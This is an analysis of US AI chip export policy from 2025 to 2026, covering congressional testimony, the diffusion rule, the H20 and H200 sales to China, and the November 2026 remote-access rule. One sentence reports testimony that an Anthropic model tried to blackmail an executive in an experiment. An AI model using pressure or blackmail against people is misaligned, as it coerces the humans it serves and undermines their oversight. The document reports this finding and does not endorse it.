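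Nvidia disputed that controls could create such a lead. In January 2025, it called DeepSeek's work an excellent advance and said the work complied with the export controls. In May, after Anthropic had asked for tighter limits and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". It added that China had half the world's AI researchers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", a remark Pottinger (2026) quoted to Congress in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. If Huang is right, there is no lead for the controls to protect, so the date of AGI hardly matters to the argument.

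Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia lost Chinese sales because of the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if customers and investors believe that very powerful AI is close. It also competes with Chinese companies for scarce chips. Clark told the House China committee that for two and a half years every frontier AI company had underestimated how much compute it would need and had kept buying more than it projected.

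Commercial interest doesn't explain everything Anthropic said, though. OpenAI had much the same interests, but Altman didn't ask for chip controls in his written statement. Anthropic also asked for government testing of AI models, which would burden the company. Clark told members that Anthropic's own model had tried to blackmail an executive in an experiment, a disclosure unlikely to help sell the model.

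### Witnesses from outside the companies

The two other witnesses at the June 2025 hearing were more cautious about dates. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop. He supported export controls but expected China to improve over time. He cited the controls on nuclear technology as a precedent, saying they had worked fairly well at slowing its spread, although North Korea and Iran had eventually reached or passed the nuclear threshold.

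Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, talked more about superintelligence than Clark did. He said the United States was in two races, a familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage and a race toward superintelligence that he described as "humanity against time". He said nobody knew when AGI would arrive, though he later said superintelligence could come in the next several years. His argument for chip controls was that they take effect slowly, so Congress had to act before it saw the danger. He said American officials wrote the 2022 rules long before they enforced them well.

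Beall's second race partly weakens the case for winning the first, because it matters less which country builds a superintelligent system if the main danger is that people lose control of it. Beall accepted this and recommended a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed close.

Three witnesses criticized the H200 sales before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14, 2026. Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, said the chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, drones, biological warfare and several other military uses, and that China would take market share just as "transformational capabilities are beginning to emerge". He gave two forecasts with dates, both about the race with China rather than AI itself. In one, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, expected the best American chips to go from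 five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by 2027. In the other, an Alibaba scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20% at most.

A year earlier, Pottinger and Amodei had co-written a *Wall Street Journal* article in favor of the controls. So Pottinger knew the argument that superhuman AI might arrive by 2027, but his written testimony relied on military uses and market share. He opened by asking members to imagine selling China the technology that makes American submarines quiet. He may have doubted the 2027 date, or thought that the committee would find submarines and power grids more persuasive.

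Finer (2026) was Sullivan's deputy throughout the Biden administration. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, he wrote that the administration's chip controls aimed to maintain, and in some areas increase, the American technological advantage, and that they had come "not a moment too soon" given AI's rapid advance. Sullivan's 2022 speech set a similar aim of keeping the largest possible lead. As evidence that the policy worked, Finer said Chinese officials had gradually moved it to the top of their list of complaints, alongside Taiwan. But China would have disliked the controls whether or not they slowed its AI, so its complaints don't show that the policy worked.

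Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, based his argument on chip scarcity. He said that Nvidia had repeatedly declared itself sold out and that packaging and high-bandwidth memory had become bottlenecks, so selling to China would help Chinese industry and hold back American industry. His argument is strongest while chips are scarce, and would hold even if AI stopped improving.

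David Feith, another former Trump official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that export controls mattered for preserving American technological, economic and security advantages. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) called the moment a historic opportunity. Tarun Chhabra, the former Biden official who had since joined Anthropic, told senators in December 2025 that Xi Jinping had admitted China lacked key technologies and had to "face up to the gap" (Chhabra 2025).

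### What members said

Members of Congress were more willing than officials to talk about AGI. At the June 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Ritchie Torres, also a Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the 21st century. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the blog thezvi, includes the verdict that the hearing was "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

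None of these three gave a date for AGI. Krishnamoorthi's questions about selling chips to China concerned military modernization and human rights abuses. Torres asked Clark about a flaw in the controls, which had allowed chips with fast memory. Torres was probably thinking of the H20. Clark answered that Commerce needed more technical staff but did not say whether he agreed that this was a flaw.

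Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came closest to Amodei's last step. In his opening remarks at a January 2026 hearing (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms*, 2026), he said AI works to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". He spent most of the speech on weapons, intelligence and command. The only timeframe he mentioned came from a Pentagon strategy that expected AI to change the character of war over the next decade.

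Others relied on older reasons. Ted Cruz opened the May 2025 Senate hearing by saying that AI might be as transformative as the internet or more so, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which BIS had cited in 2022, but concluded that the diffusion rule would have handed markets to China. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the subcommittee that oversees BIS, described a "historic inflection point" for several technologies in June 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing* (2025). Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that he said in November that China would use loopholes in the chipmaking controls for its military and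 to pursue technological dominance.

### Do the dates come from companies?

| Date | Committee | Witness and employer | When powerful AI arrives | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Altman, OpenAI | AGI before January 2029 | 5, but not offered for chip controls |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Smith, Microsoft | Compared AI to electricity | 2 |
| June 12, 2025 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Kessler, BIS | No date reported | 2 |
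| June 25, 2025 | House China committee | Clark, Anthropic | Buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | 4 and 5 |
| June 25, 2025 | House China committee | Beall, AI Policy Network | Unknown, perhaps several years for superintelligence | 5, hedged |
| June 25, 2025 | House China committee | Mahnken, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | Nearly impossible to predict | 1 and 2 |
| January 14, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Pottinger, Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Beginning to emerge | 1 and 2, with a trace of 5 |
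| January 14, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Cass, American Compass | No date | 1 and 2 |
| January 14, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Finer, Yale Law School | No date | 2, some 3 |
| April 23, 2026 | House Appropriations subcommittee | Lutnick, Commerce | No date reported | Enforcement |
| July 14, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Kessler, BIS | No date | Enforcement, some 2 |

The firm dates came from companies, especially the two that were trying to build AGI. Think tank witnesses, like officials, were less definite about dates than Clark. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, did include dates, but they were forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said AGI was probably three to five years away. Sullivan had also quoted other people's forecasts on the diffusion rule's launch call.

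Three or four companies may account for most of the dates Congress has heard. They know their own unreleased models better than anyone else, but they have similar incentives and have hired many of the same people. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three or four independent forecasters would be.

The table covers few hearings, and all the officials in it served under President Trump, so it can't show how Estevez and Kendler defended the controls before Congress in 2023 and 2024.

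### The five bills

Lawmakers have proposed several bills to tighten the controls or take some decisions away from the administration. Five of them have drawn the most attention:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, as it reviews arms sales | House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it on January 21, 2026 |
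| Chip Security Act | Require chips to verify their location, and sellers to report diversion | Sponsors introduced it in May 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers priority over buyers in countries such as China | Senate put it in its 2025 defense bill, but negotiators dropped it that December |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control access to chips over the internet | House passed it in January 2026 |
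| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | Part of the 2026 push in the House for tighter tool controls |

On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a wider group of export control bills. Bloomberg Law expected objections from the White House and from companies worried about limits on chip tools (*AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House*, 2026). Supporters also tried to attach four of the five bills to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore often carries measures that might not get their own vote.

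The sponsors' reasons are of the first two types. Mast said that AI OVERWATCH would keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, a cosponsor who chairs the China committee, called the chips foundational to economic growth and military power (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, as introduced, contains a statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide and that better tracking could allow larger exports to partners. In the GAIN AI Act, the Senate stated a policy of denying licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and of restricting foreign sales while American customers were waiting. Neither statement includes a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

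The Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act aim to close gaps in existing controls, the first on rented computing power and the second on equipment made by allies. Any of the five types of reason could justify both bills. Pottinger asked Congress to close both gaps, and Beall recommended the remote access bill by name.

Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He and his colleagues evidently felt free to write about AGI in legislation, but when they wrote about exports, they gave reasons that would also persuade members who thought AGI was decades away.

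Congress's pace doesn't suggest that members planned around Clark's date either. In June 2025 he told them that transformative technology would arrive in about 18 months, or around December 2026. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH seven months later. Even after passage, a chip law needs time to work, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have.

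## Why did the Trump administration drop the diffusion rule and promote chip exports?

Trump officials dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, saying it burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. They promoted exports instead, arguing that the country whose chips and models the world uses most will lead in AI. That summer they used a version of this argument to justify selling chips to China. Two senior White House advisers also said publicly that fears of imminent AGI had been mistaken, though they didn't offer this as the reason for selling chips.

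### The withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (May 13, 2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia, Oracle and European officials had made much the same complaints in January.

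BIS did not estimate the costs or say whether it still believed its January forecast about the dangers of the next generation of models. It may have abandoned the forecast, or still believed it but thought the rule was a bad response.

The diplomatic objection was immediately useful because Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi company. Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

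BIS kept part of the case for controls in guidance it issued the same day. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025), it wrote that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. It named three activities that may need a license when the people involved know that a model will serve such a purpose:

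- selling chips to a foreign cloud company that will train the model for a party based in an embargoed country
- changing the use of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they train such a model
- helping with the training as an American, under a contract or otherwise

The law firm Reed Smith's alert *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes these as "catch-all" controls, which depend on what the seller knows about how the chips will be used. If a Malaysian data center trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, for example, the seller of the chips needs no license under this guidance unless it knows of a military or weapons purpose. Under the diffusion rule, the same data center would have faced limits on how many chips it could buy, whoever its customers were.

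BIS did ask sellers to check large buyers more closely. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing Integrated* describes extra checks on data centers above 10 megawatts. Data centers of that size could give Chinese developers a large amount of computing power. Ten megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling.

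BIS gave the first type of reason here, military use, in the same cautious wording it had used since 2023. It didn't claim that models were improving quickly, and a model that could only sort satellite photographs for an intelligence service would be enough to justify the guidance.

### Why market share?

David Sacks, a technology investor who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the positive case for exports most often. According to CIO Dive, he listed three ways to win the AI race: innovating faster, building the most infrastructure and developing the biggest ecosystem. He based his case for exports on the third. If Huawei had 80% of the world market in five years, he said, "that means we lost."

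The argument is based on the history of software platforms. Developers write programs for the system that most customers use, and customers choose the system with the most programs. In AI, engineers learn the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and a company that later switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest its code. Sales also pay for the next generation of chips. On this view, a government that refuses to sell to a willing buyer pushes that buyer toward Chinese chips, and the buyer's engineers then write programs for those chips instead. Sacks said the Biden administration had made this mistake with the Gulf states. He cited 5G phone networks, where Huawei won many customers abroad, as an example of the outcome to avoid.

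Sacks also thought the opportunity was temporary. Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* quotes him as saying that Americans would regret not saturating world demand "while we have this market to ourselves." In his argument, the opportunity would end when Huawei could export good chips in large numbers, regardless of how capable AI was by then.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said of the AI race with China in September 2025 that "the metric is market share." Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that he suggested counting the tokens, or pieces of text, that models process on each country's technology. Axios called this aspirational because nobody outside China can easily measure how much work Chinese systems do.

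The comparison with software platforms fits chips better than chatbots. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, wrote in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025) that he had changed his main model several times that year. He also wrote that the leading models run on three different sets of chips, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and that users barely notice. So a country that buys American chips may keep buying them because its engineers know the software, but nothing similar ties its people to American chatbots.

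### The Action Plan and the export order

The administration made market share an official policy goal on July 23, 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They added that failing to meet other countries' demand for AI would be an "unforced error", because those countries would turn to America's rivals.

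On the same day Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It told Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for particular countries or regions. A package had to include:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models, with measures to keep them secure
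- applications for some purpose, such as health care or farming

Commerce would choose the best proposals, and other agencies could support them with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. Companies still had to follow export controls. The Biden administration also wanted the world to use American AI, but it limited how much computing power any one country could hold. The order contains no such limit, and applicants only have to explain who will build, own and run the data centers.

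The order contains only one forecast about AI, that it will shape growth, security and competitiveness "for decades to come". A policy based on a forecast spanning decades does not need an early deadline, and this reason belongs almost entirely to the second type, technological leadership.

The Action Plan is more mixed. It calls for denying computing power to adversaries, which it describes as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. It proposes using location features on chips to check that none are in countries of concern, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. It also says that the most powerful models may pose new risks "in the near future" in hacking and weapons development, and that American models are likely to be a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This is close to what BIS wrote under Biden, and belongs to the third type, continuing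 progress.

Elsewhere, America's AI Action Plan describes slow adoption by large organizations, and not necessarily a shortage of models, as the obstacle to AI's full potential. It makes adoption by hospitals a priority, which would probably matter less to someone who expected AGI within two years than to someone who expected it in ten.

### The H20: stopped in April, allowed in July

The ban on selling the best chips to China was separate from the diffusion rule. It dated from 2022 and survived the rule's withdrawal. The administration first tightened the ban. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. *Nvidia discloses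 that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* (Feng, 2025) reports that Nvidia disclosed the $5.5 billion cost in a filing, where it also wrote that the government was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

That reason goes back to 2022, when BIS cited supercomputers used for weapons design. An outside group quoted in the Fidelity report said the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of the supercomputer rules. The example shows how a rule about weapons research could also restrict commercial AI.

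Three months later the administration reversed itself. Nvidia said on July 14 that it would soon resume sales, and the next day officials gave several reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were linked to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China (Newsio, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI*, 2025). He also wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). Sacks called the H20 "deprecated" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025).

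Lutnick said the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China can build, so that China keeps buying American chips. This brings back the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, but measures the gap from Huawei's best chip instead of America's. As Huawei improves, the chips that American companies are allowed to sell have to improve too, or Chinese buyers won't want them.

The argument also depends on China being willing to buy the chips. Beijing told its technology companies to stop ordering the H20, and Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* reports that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. Chinese officials may have wanted to help Huawei anyway, but being told that the sales were meant to make China dependent gave them a good reason to look for other suppliers.

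In August the administration also asked for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. Axios noted that this took money from the American companies the policy was meant to strengthen. The arrangement was also legally doubtful, because ECRA forbids charging a fee for a license application.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He said this would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. He added that American customers were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the deal excluded.

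The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's and 6.7 times the H20's 2,368, and it has more and faster memory than the H100. Analysts put the TPP of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, at about 12,000, so the H200 fits Lutnick's description of one step ahead.

BIS put the decision into its regulations on January 15, 2026, replacing presumed denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the agency seems to have drawn the line just above a product already on sale. Besides the cap on volume, BIS set these conditions:

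- **American supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports may not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Customers.** The sale must comply with the controls on military uses and users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
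- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications in the United States, though it may test a sample of a batch.
- **Route.** Only exports from the United States qualify. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

The last condition means that chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, so the government could collect its share without charging for the license.

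The cap is generous for a chip that has sold well. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could buy 300,000, six times what the diffusion rule allocated to Switzerland or Portugal for three years. Because the cap depends on past American purchases of the same chip, it wouldn't shrink when Americans moved on to a better one. However, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few had been shipped.

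BIS gave its reasons in two sentences. It cited the need to maintain American technological superiority, and found the change "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". It never explained how selling better chips to China would do this. The preamble doesn't mention AGI. It also leaves out Huawei, market share and Chinese dependence, though officials had been making those arguments in interviews since the summer. BIS said a little more about the conditions, which were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Any US lead would meet that goal, whereas Sullivan had asked for the largest possible lead.

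BIS claimed an exemption from Trump's order on cutting regulation, saying the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. It expected the rule to add 100 license applications a year, compared with the 1,700 it had expected from the 2022 rule.

### What Trump officials said about AGI

Sacks gave his fullest view on August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote in a social media post that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reported in Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025; reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). In those narratives, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specializing in areas such as coding and mathematics. He added that models couldn't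 set their own objectives and needed people to check their work, and called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself."

He acknowledged that this could change. His evidence was also about how close the competitors were to each other, which is a poor measure of how fast they were all improving, since five companies could reach AGI in the same month.

Krishnan was blunter. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sullivan had asked technologists about *AI 2027*, a scenario of superhuman AI written by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Later that year its writers said that progress was somewhat slower than they had imagined. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will lead to AGI, reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*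 that Krishnan took note, and that Vice President Vance had once mentioned the scenario. But Kokotajlo still put AGI around 2030, within the five years over which Sacks wanted to measure market share.

Mowshowitz objected that GPT-5 couldn't support the conclusion. He considered the model in line with the trend and a very large improvement on GPT-4. He thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but complained that officials were using it to shape policy as if AGI were decades away. In an earlier post, *GPT-5* (2025), he had warned that the model's clumsy launch would give Washington the false impression that there was little progress toward AGI.

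In January 2026, Sacks was still warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by that spring, White House officials had come to see Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security risk because it was so good at finding ways to break into computers. They opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 organizations to about 120. By June, Fortune was calling Sacks the former AI czar.

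Officials were reacting to what Mythos could already do, not forecasting AGI. The change also didn't end the case for exports. In September 2026, Lutnick still called the worldwide success of American technology "an incredibly important part of my portfolio", according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026).

### Does the policy assume that AI will progress slowly?

At a September 2025 event where Krishnan also spoke, Amodei said that selling chips to China defeats the purpose, because even older ones help it improve its models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its development. Both effects can be real, but the chips start helping China when they arrive, while slowing Huawei takes years.

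An invented example shows how much the answer depends on timing. Suppose Huawei makes 200,000 AI chips in the first year and, without American competition, doubles its output every year. If American companies also sell China 200,000 equally good chips a year, Huawei has less money to invest and its output grows by only 50% a year.

| Year | China's new chips, no US sales | China's new chips, with US sales | Running total, no US sales | Running total, with US sales |
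|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 650,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,550,000 |
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 875,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,425,000 |

The sales leave China with more computing power for three years and less from the fourth year on. They help the United States if decisive AI arrives in the tenth year, but they are a mistake if it arrives in the second, because a larger American market share in the fifth year would come too late to help.

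The example favors Krishnan's argument because it assumes that the sales slow Huawei. If factories limit how much Huawei can make, as Kessler's estimate to Congress suggests, it will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Beijing can also order companies to buy from Huawei, as its instruction on the H20 suggests. In either case, Huawei would still double its output every year, and the American chips would add to China's total in every row.

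A supporter of the sales could reply that dependence is useful on any timeline. If AI suddenly became dangerous, the US government could stop the sales, and Huawei would be less prepared to replace the missing chips. In the example, a cutoff at the start of the third year leaves China with 450,000 new chips that year, compared with 800,000 if Americans had never sold any. By the end of that year, China has 1,350,000 chips in total, slightly fewer than the 1,400,000 it would have had without the sales.

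A cutoff would help only from the third year. Chips already delivered would keep running, so China would be ahead for the first two years whatever Washington did. The government would also have to recognize the danger in time and be willing to stop a profitable trade, after reversing itself on the H20 within three months. The magnets Lutnick cited are a better example of a benefit that doesn't depend on AI progress, because American factories needed them immediately.

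Fast progress alone doesn't refute the market-share case, either. A lead measured in months has lasting effects only if it grows, for example because AI speeds up AI research. That is the last step in Amodei's argument, and Sacks's post mainly attacked it. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 but agreed with Sacks that rivals would have it a few months later could support exporting chips to most of the world, and might see little harm in selling some to China. The policy therefore mostly assumes that no country will pull away from the others, which is more likely if progress is slow but doesn't depend on it.

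The case for selling to allies and the Gulf states depends even less on a forecast, whereas the H200 decision relies much more heavily on one because it gives a rival computing power now in return for an advantage later.

The timing suggests that skepticism about AGI didn't produce the policy. Officials were already making the market-share argument before the H20 decision in July, and GPT-5, which Krishnan and Sacks took as evidence for their skepticism, came out in August. They may have had doubts earlier, though, and people who doubt that AGI is near will find an argument about the next decade's customers more attractive.

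### How the reasons grade

| Date | Document or statement | Type of reason | Closest approach to a forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | 2 | None |
| May 13, 2025 | Guidance on training AI models | 1 | Training "has the potential to enable" military uses |
| July 15, 2025 | Lutnick and Sacks on the H20 | 2, plus a trade deal | None reported |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | 2, some 1 and 3 | New risks from the most powerful models "in the near future" |
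| July 23, 2025 | Export order | 2 | AI will matter "for decades to come" |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump on the H200 | 2, plus jobs and revenue | None |
| January 15, 2026 | Rule on case-by-case review | 2, with a trace of 1 | None |

The five types cover reasons for restricting chips, so they don't include the trade deal, jobs, revenue, or the remarks by Sacks and Krishnan denying that AGI was near. No official cited a lead measured in months as a reason for any of these decisions. Sacks's five-year horizon comes closest to the fourth type, but he was choosing when to count customers and didn't say that anything would be settled by then.

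## What reasons does the November 2026 replacement rule give?

BIS's main reason was that Chinese companies could get around the existing chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. It released the interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS gives no date for AGI or forecast of what AI models will be able to do in its announcement or in the passages of the preamble that law firms have quoted. But it repeatedly uses the term "super intelligence", which had become the government's name for AI in general.

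### What needs a license

A company that rents computing power uses chips in someone else's data center, usually over the internet, and never receives them. Under the rule, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if the seller knows that the data center gives companies from Macau, China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is 758 H100s. National Law Review puts the equivalent in newer hardware at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five racks of 72 each. Running 758 H100s would take about one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told sellers in May 2025 to check their buyers more closely.

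If a Japanese data center rents 400 H100s to a Chinese robotics company, those chips total 6.3 million TPP, and a seller can ship the data center more chips without a license. If the Chinese company also gets 400 H100s at a linked site in South Korea, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the seller needs a license. BIS also counts chips rented by an intermediary, such as a Dutch customer training a model for the Chinese company.

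Sellers have to obtain the data center's own checks on its customers, including checks on who owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't supply this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use. The data center's owner also needs permission to start serving such customers with chips already installed. Owners who were serving them before the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

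The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the United Arab Emirates gets easier terms, with a presumption of approval for most shipments that need a license. BIS also made it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Holland & Knight points out that this change will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that BIS hasn't already approved.

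### Why does renting count as a danger?

BIS wrote that it wanted to stop some foreign actors from using computing power "based on U.S. technology" to threaten American security and foreign policy. It called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In other words, if it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own 1,000 H100s in Shanghai, it is also dangerous for it to use 1,000 H100s located in Malaysia.

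This argument is only as strong as the reasons BIS gave between 2022 and 2024 for keeping the chips out of China, which were mostly about weapons, military planning and surveillance. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), written for the firm's clients, adds the missing step that advanced AI chips could aid military services.

Some of the borrowed reasons apply poorly to renting computing power. Chinese weapons designers would take a great risk by running nuclear simulations in a commercial data center abroad, where the operator or a foreign intelligence agency might see them. Training a large AI model fits much better, because a company can train the model abroad and copy the finished weights home. BIS seems to have had this in mind, since the preamble extends the control to customers who are "training SI [super intelligence] models for" a company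 from an embargoed country or providing it with such models.

The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that BIS worries more about generative models, whose progress has led some people to forecast AGI. The rule doesn't apply to computing power used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images, software or other content. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent 5,000 H100s to recommend shoes, but the supplier would need a license if the shop also used them for a chatbot. But an official could worry about generative models because of what they can already do, such as writing code that breaks into computers.

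The threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s, is far too low to single out the most advanced models. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, the amount at which the diffusion rule began to control model weights. They could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. BIS may have set the limit low because a company could rent from many unlinked data centers at once. The rule therefore also reaches ordinary Chinese technology companies that have no prospect of building AGI.

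Two other features are hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of Chinese AI. First, BIS will review rental applications case by case, while a Chinese company that tried to buy B200s, which are well above the January 2026 limits, would face a presumption of denial. In principle, it is now easier to rent these chips than to buy them. Second, National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips there. A model that a Chinese company trains in Virginia is as capable as one it trains in Thailand. However, American officials can more easily watch and cut off a provider in Virginia, and the rent goes to a business in the United States, which suits the administration's policy of promoting American technology.

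### Does the rule say anything about the future?

BIS comes closest to a forecast when it explains why it acted. According to VOA, it warned that cloud computing and "super intelligence infrastructure" are advancing so fast that it is increasingly easy for people abroad to use American computing power remotely. This resembles the third type of reason, continuing rapid progress with no date, but BIS was describing access to the chips and made no claim about how capable models will become.

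CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes the department's statement, which calls the United States the global leader in the field and promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting sensitive technologies. This reason is of the second type, technological leadership, and repeats the aim of the 2025 export order. Commerce doesn't say how far ahead the United States is or how long it needs to stay ahead.

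BIS has worried about rented computing power for years, and has given a different reason for restricting it almost every time:

| Date | BIS's position on rented computing power | Danger it named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Still evaluating how to respond | China could undermine the 2022 controls |
| January 2025 | Restrict the training of the largest closed models for Chinese companies | What the next generation of models would enable |
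| May 2025 | Require a license when those involved know of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose | Military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction |
| November 2026 | Require a license above 12 million TPP for almost any purpose | Evasion of the existing controls |

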